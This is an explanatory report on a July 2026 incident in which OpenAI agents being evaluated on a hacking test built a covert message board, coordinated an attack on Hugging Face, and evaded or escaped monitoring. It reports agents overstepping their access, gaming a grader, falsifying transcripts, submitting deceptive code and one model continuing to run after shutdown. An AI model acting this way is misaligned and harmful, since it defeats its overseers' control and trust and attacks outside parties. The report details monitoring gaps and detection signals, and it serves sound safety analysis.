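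A central observer, like a gateway inside one company, is a single point of failure. An attacker who controlled it could suppress alarms or stop everyone's work. Several intermediaries would reduce this danger, but each would again have only part of the record. The Chicago exchange's safeguard affected only one market, acted automatically and ended after five seconds. An intermediary for AI agents could have similar limits. It could hold requests only on its own platform, and only for a few minutes unless a person extends the hold. Each organisation should keep its own observer running even if there is an intermediary.

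Many pairs of companies need no intermediary. The company and its customer could agree by contract on a shared task identifier, the meaning of terms such as "invoice date", and how long each side keeps its logs. The contract could also require each company to pause its agent after three rejections of the same invoice and to name a person who will answer the other's questions. The pause would stop the invoice loop without either company giving its logs to an outsider.

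## What monitoring caught and missed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed the episode in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents built an unapproved message board inside an internal store of software packages, one of the few services they could all reach, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in about five days.

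The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents soon worked out the answers the test expected, but they believed a grader would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the attack didn't help them.

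About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the agents divided the work

The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent shared its notes, and the second became a coordinator. It assigned some agents to look for a way to substitute an easier task, others to find ways to alter records, and others to interfere with the grading. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

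Some agents became recruiters, looking for agents that had almost used up their budgets and persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the others useful information. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the work and new coordinators took over.

The group also developed rules that let an agent own a shared tool, put work on hold or veto a proposal. These rules sometimes failed. For example, one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead because nobody had replied. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

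An observer could easily have mistaken some of this for good conduct. One agent asked the board for permission to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. The e-mail would have gone out from a computer that the agents had already broken into. Another agent refused permission on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed.

METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that refused to take part and a few that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The agents shared their objections only with each other, and no person was reading them.

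### What was visible and who noticed

The table combines the dates in OpenAI's and METR's accounts and gives times in UTC. "None on record" means neither account mentions an alert or a response.

| Date | What was visible | Who or what noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking for a missing file, and others find such notes and add their own | None on record | None on record |
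| Late May | Agents use the board and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | None on record |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store and scan the internal network | A security tool flags the scan, and responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the board | On-call staff advise that the run can continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic puts the store out of action | Monitoring raises an alert, and responders find an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI takes the store offline and withdraws the agents' credentials |
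| 6–7 July | The rebuilt store starts without the old board | None on record | OpenAI blocks the known weakness and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start two new boards | None on record | None on record |
| 10 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and share them | None on record | None on record |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack | Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts the agents out on 13 July |
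| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | OpenAI learns of it from the disclosure | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 July | Someone or something makes unusual use of credentials linked to the package store | OpenAI's security tool, at 12:03 | Responders begin to stop ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | Hugging Face credentials turn up among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI's responders, and Hugging Face confirms the match | OpenAI blocks the test, disables 311 parts of the store used for messages and discloses its role |
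| 23–29 July | One version of the research model is still running after the main shutdown | OpenAI | OpenAI shuts down the model family by 23 July, stops all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and stops the remaining version on 29 July |

The June alert worked, and two weeks before the attack responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using an improvised message board and probing the internal network. The failure came in the decision that followed, because the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand why contact between the agents mattered. They treated the problem as a weakness in the package store, and the rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect.

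No OpenAI monitor stopped the attack either. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that METR's AI readers had identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face then shut out the rest.

Agents' later activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. Responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, during which the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two incidents a day later because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. Neither company could have made this match from its own records alone.

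### Which monitoring was switched off

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The test also ran without the instructions, surrounding software and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses to restrict what its customers' agents do.

OpenAI had never run the monitors that read agents' written reasoning on these evaluations, so it had none to switch off. It had concentrated them on its staff's coding agents and many of its large training runs. The 99.9% coverage reported in June applied only to internal coding traffic.

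Ordinary security monitoring produced the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. They were for a network scan, an outage and odd use of credentials, respectively. All three were side effects of the agents' cooperation, which the monitoring did not detect.

METR thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it didn't test this. They were switched off because blocking hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking ability. The agents' reasoning was also left unread, although a monitor could have read it and alerted a person without changing what the model was able to do.

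### The earlier methods, tested in hindsight

The following estimates rely on signals chosen in hindsight, after the investigators had explained the incident. No published data show how often the same signals would appear in harmless runs. The times in the table are measured back from 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face.

| Signal | Earliest plausible alarm | Time before the breach |
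|---|---|---|
| A message between isolated agents | 12 May, and again on the afternoon of 8 July | Almost 60 days, and about 60 hours |
| The rate of messages | By 02:00 on 9 July | About 50 hours |
| Many assignments from one agent | During 9 July | More than a day |
| Most agents making the same unusual choice | During 11 July | None |

The link between isolated agents is the strongest signal. A graph of their traffic should have had no edges, so an observer did not need a record of normal behaviour to detect the link. However, it needed the package store's logs, because the messages never passed through an approved channel. Before the July rebuild, many agents shared one login to the store, which would have made it hard to tell which agent had written a note and which had read it.

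An observer could have compared the store's contents with the software packages that agents were supposed to fetch. METR examined OpenAI's 20 July copy of the part of the store that held the main board. Apart from the messages, fewer than 5% of the entries looked like ordinary use.

Someone might reasonably have mistaken the first note, on 12 May, for a stray file, but not the traffic on 8 July. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or almost 400 an hour. With a normal rate of zero and the settings from the earlier CUSUM example, 16 messages in one hour would have raised an alarm. When agents should not be in contact at all, the first message is already a signal and counting adds little to it, but a count does help distinguish an isolated note from large-scale communication.

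A large share of assignments coming from one agent would have been a weaker clue. The coordinator sent close to 20% of all assignments on 9 July, but its share had fallen to about 5% by 11 July because other coordinators had become active. An alarm based on one dominant agent would therefore have become less likely to trigger as the attack grew. The observer would also have had to recognise which messages were assignments to measure these shares, and METR calls its own figures uncertain.

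The check for uniform decisions, which triggers when more than half of the agents make the same unusual choice within ten minutes, would have missed the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around that time joined the attack, but over several hours, with about 100 joining in the busiest hour. A longer window would have caught the change, but only after the attack had begun.

An observer that could read only some transcripts should have started with long runs on the unsolved tasks. These tasks were only 22% of the test but dominated the board, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join it. OpenAI reports identifying the tasks during its investigation, but an observer might have identified them in advance from earlier test results, because no model had solved them before the incident.

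Anyone reading those transcripts would have found plain evidence, such as one agent's reasoning that described the board as a "covert mailbox among agents". OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so the result is little evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

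An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the run. Under the rule for choosing an intervention, pausing would have been sensible even if serious harm seemed unlikely, because a pause would have delayed an evaluation, while the possible harm from continuing included an attack on another company.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts with AI

METR and Redwood's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. They spent six days at OpenAI and had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The computing cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript including the work on the message board, and OpenAI covered it with free credits.

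The investigators first had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, chosen mostly by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to their authors and found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. A larger check by OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had accessed the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

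The investigators repeated the check with 100 random messages. Their AI readers found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Some activity was still missing, partly because agents' machines had reset and some transcripts ended early. The final set held a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. Anyone auditing an observer could do the same check by taking a sample from one record and looking for it in another.

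The AI readers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the reader's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

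The readers also missed cases and raised false alarms. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. A search for altered records missed several known examples, including one by the agent that founded the main board.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice for an independent review, because copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that its readers had lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The investigators spot-checked the readers' work where they could.

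### Transcripts that were false in places

Agents wanted to deceive the grader they imagined was reading their transcripts, and some found ways to falsify them. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations it found were small, obvious tests.

The true share is probably higher because the search missed some cases. More skilful changes might also leave no trace in the transcript. METR thinks large hidden changes are unlikely because it would expect to have also seen some attempts of intermediate skill.

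OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. These findings seem to conflict. They could both be true if the monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy.

The finding is a strong reason to build observers that get the effect of each action from the system that changed, as the earlier event record does. An observer with only the transcript could have read a false result and found nothing wrong with it.

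### The terms of the investigation

Outsiders asked for a fuller account before the investigation began. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for OpenAI to explain how the attack had happened. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details that others in the industry could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment by METR and Redwood Research in an update on 29 July.

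The terms of that assessment are open to criticism. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The agreement covered seven questions about the models and their behaviour. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100.

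METR responds to some of these points in the report. It took no payment apart from the computing credits, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data. METR admits that it did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

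The reply is convincing about what the agents did, because the investigators checked for themselves how complete the records were. Their additional access also changed the findings, since they learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in altering transcripts. The reply is little help on monitoring. The outside investigators didn't assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the account of which alerts fired and how staff responded comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

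### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the class of Astra, its next and more capable model, the rule also covers all other tool use. If OpenAI applies the rule everywhere, it will close the gap that left the July agents' reasoning unread.

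OpenAI has also changed its rule for responding to alarms. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June run continued even though the alarm was real, whereas the new rule calls for a pause even when staff are unsure. OpenAI is building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

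Other changes address the signals that OpenAI missed. It is adding sensors on individual machines, traps that reveal intruders and regular tests of whether its controls work. Its new plan for escalating incidents lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger, so a message board should count as a warning by itself. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without authority.

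There is little evidence of how well OpenAI's monitoring works. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' first internet access after the rebuild and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. In September, the monitoring flagged a model within 15 minutes of it reaching the internet. That was much faster, but it still didn't keep the model off the internet. One case also can't show whether the monitors would recognise a group of agents that each look harmless.

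The outside evaluators who later tested the monitoring haven't verified OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI's two accounts of the July incident don't include recall or false positive rates for the new monitors. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how many failures the monitors still miss or how often the 30-minute rule will pause harmless work.
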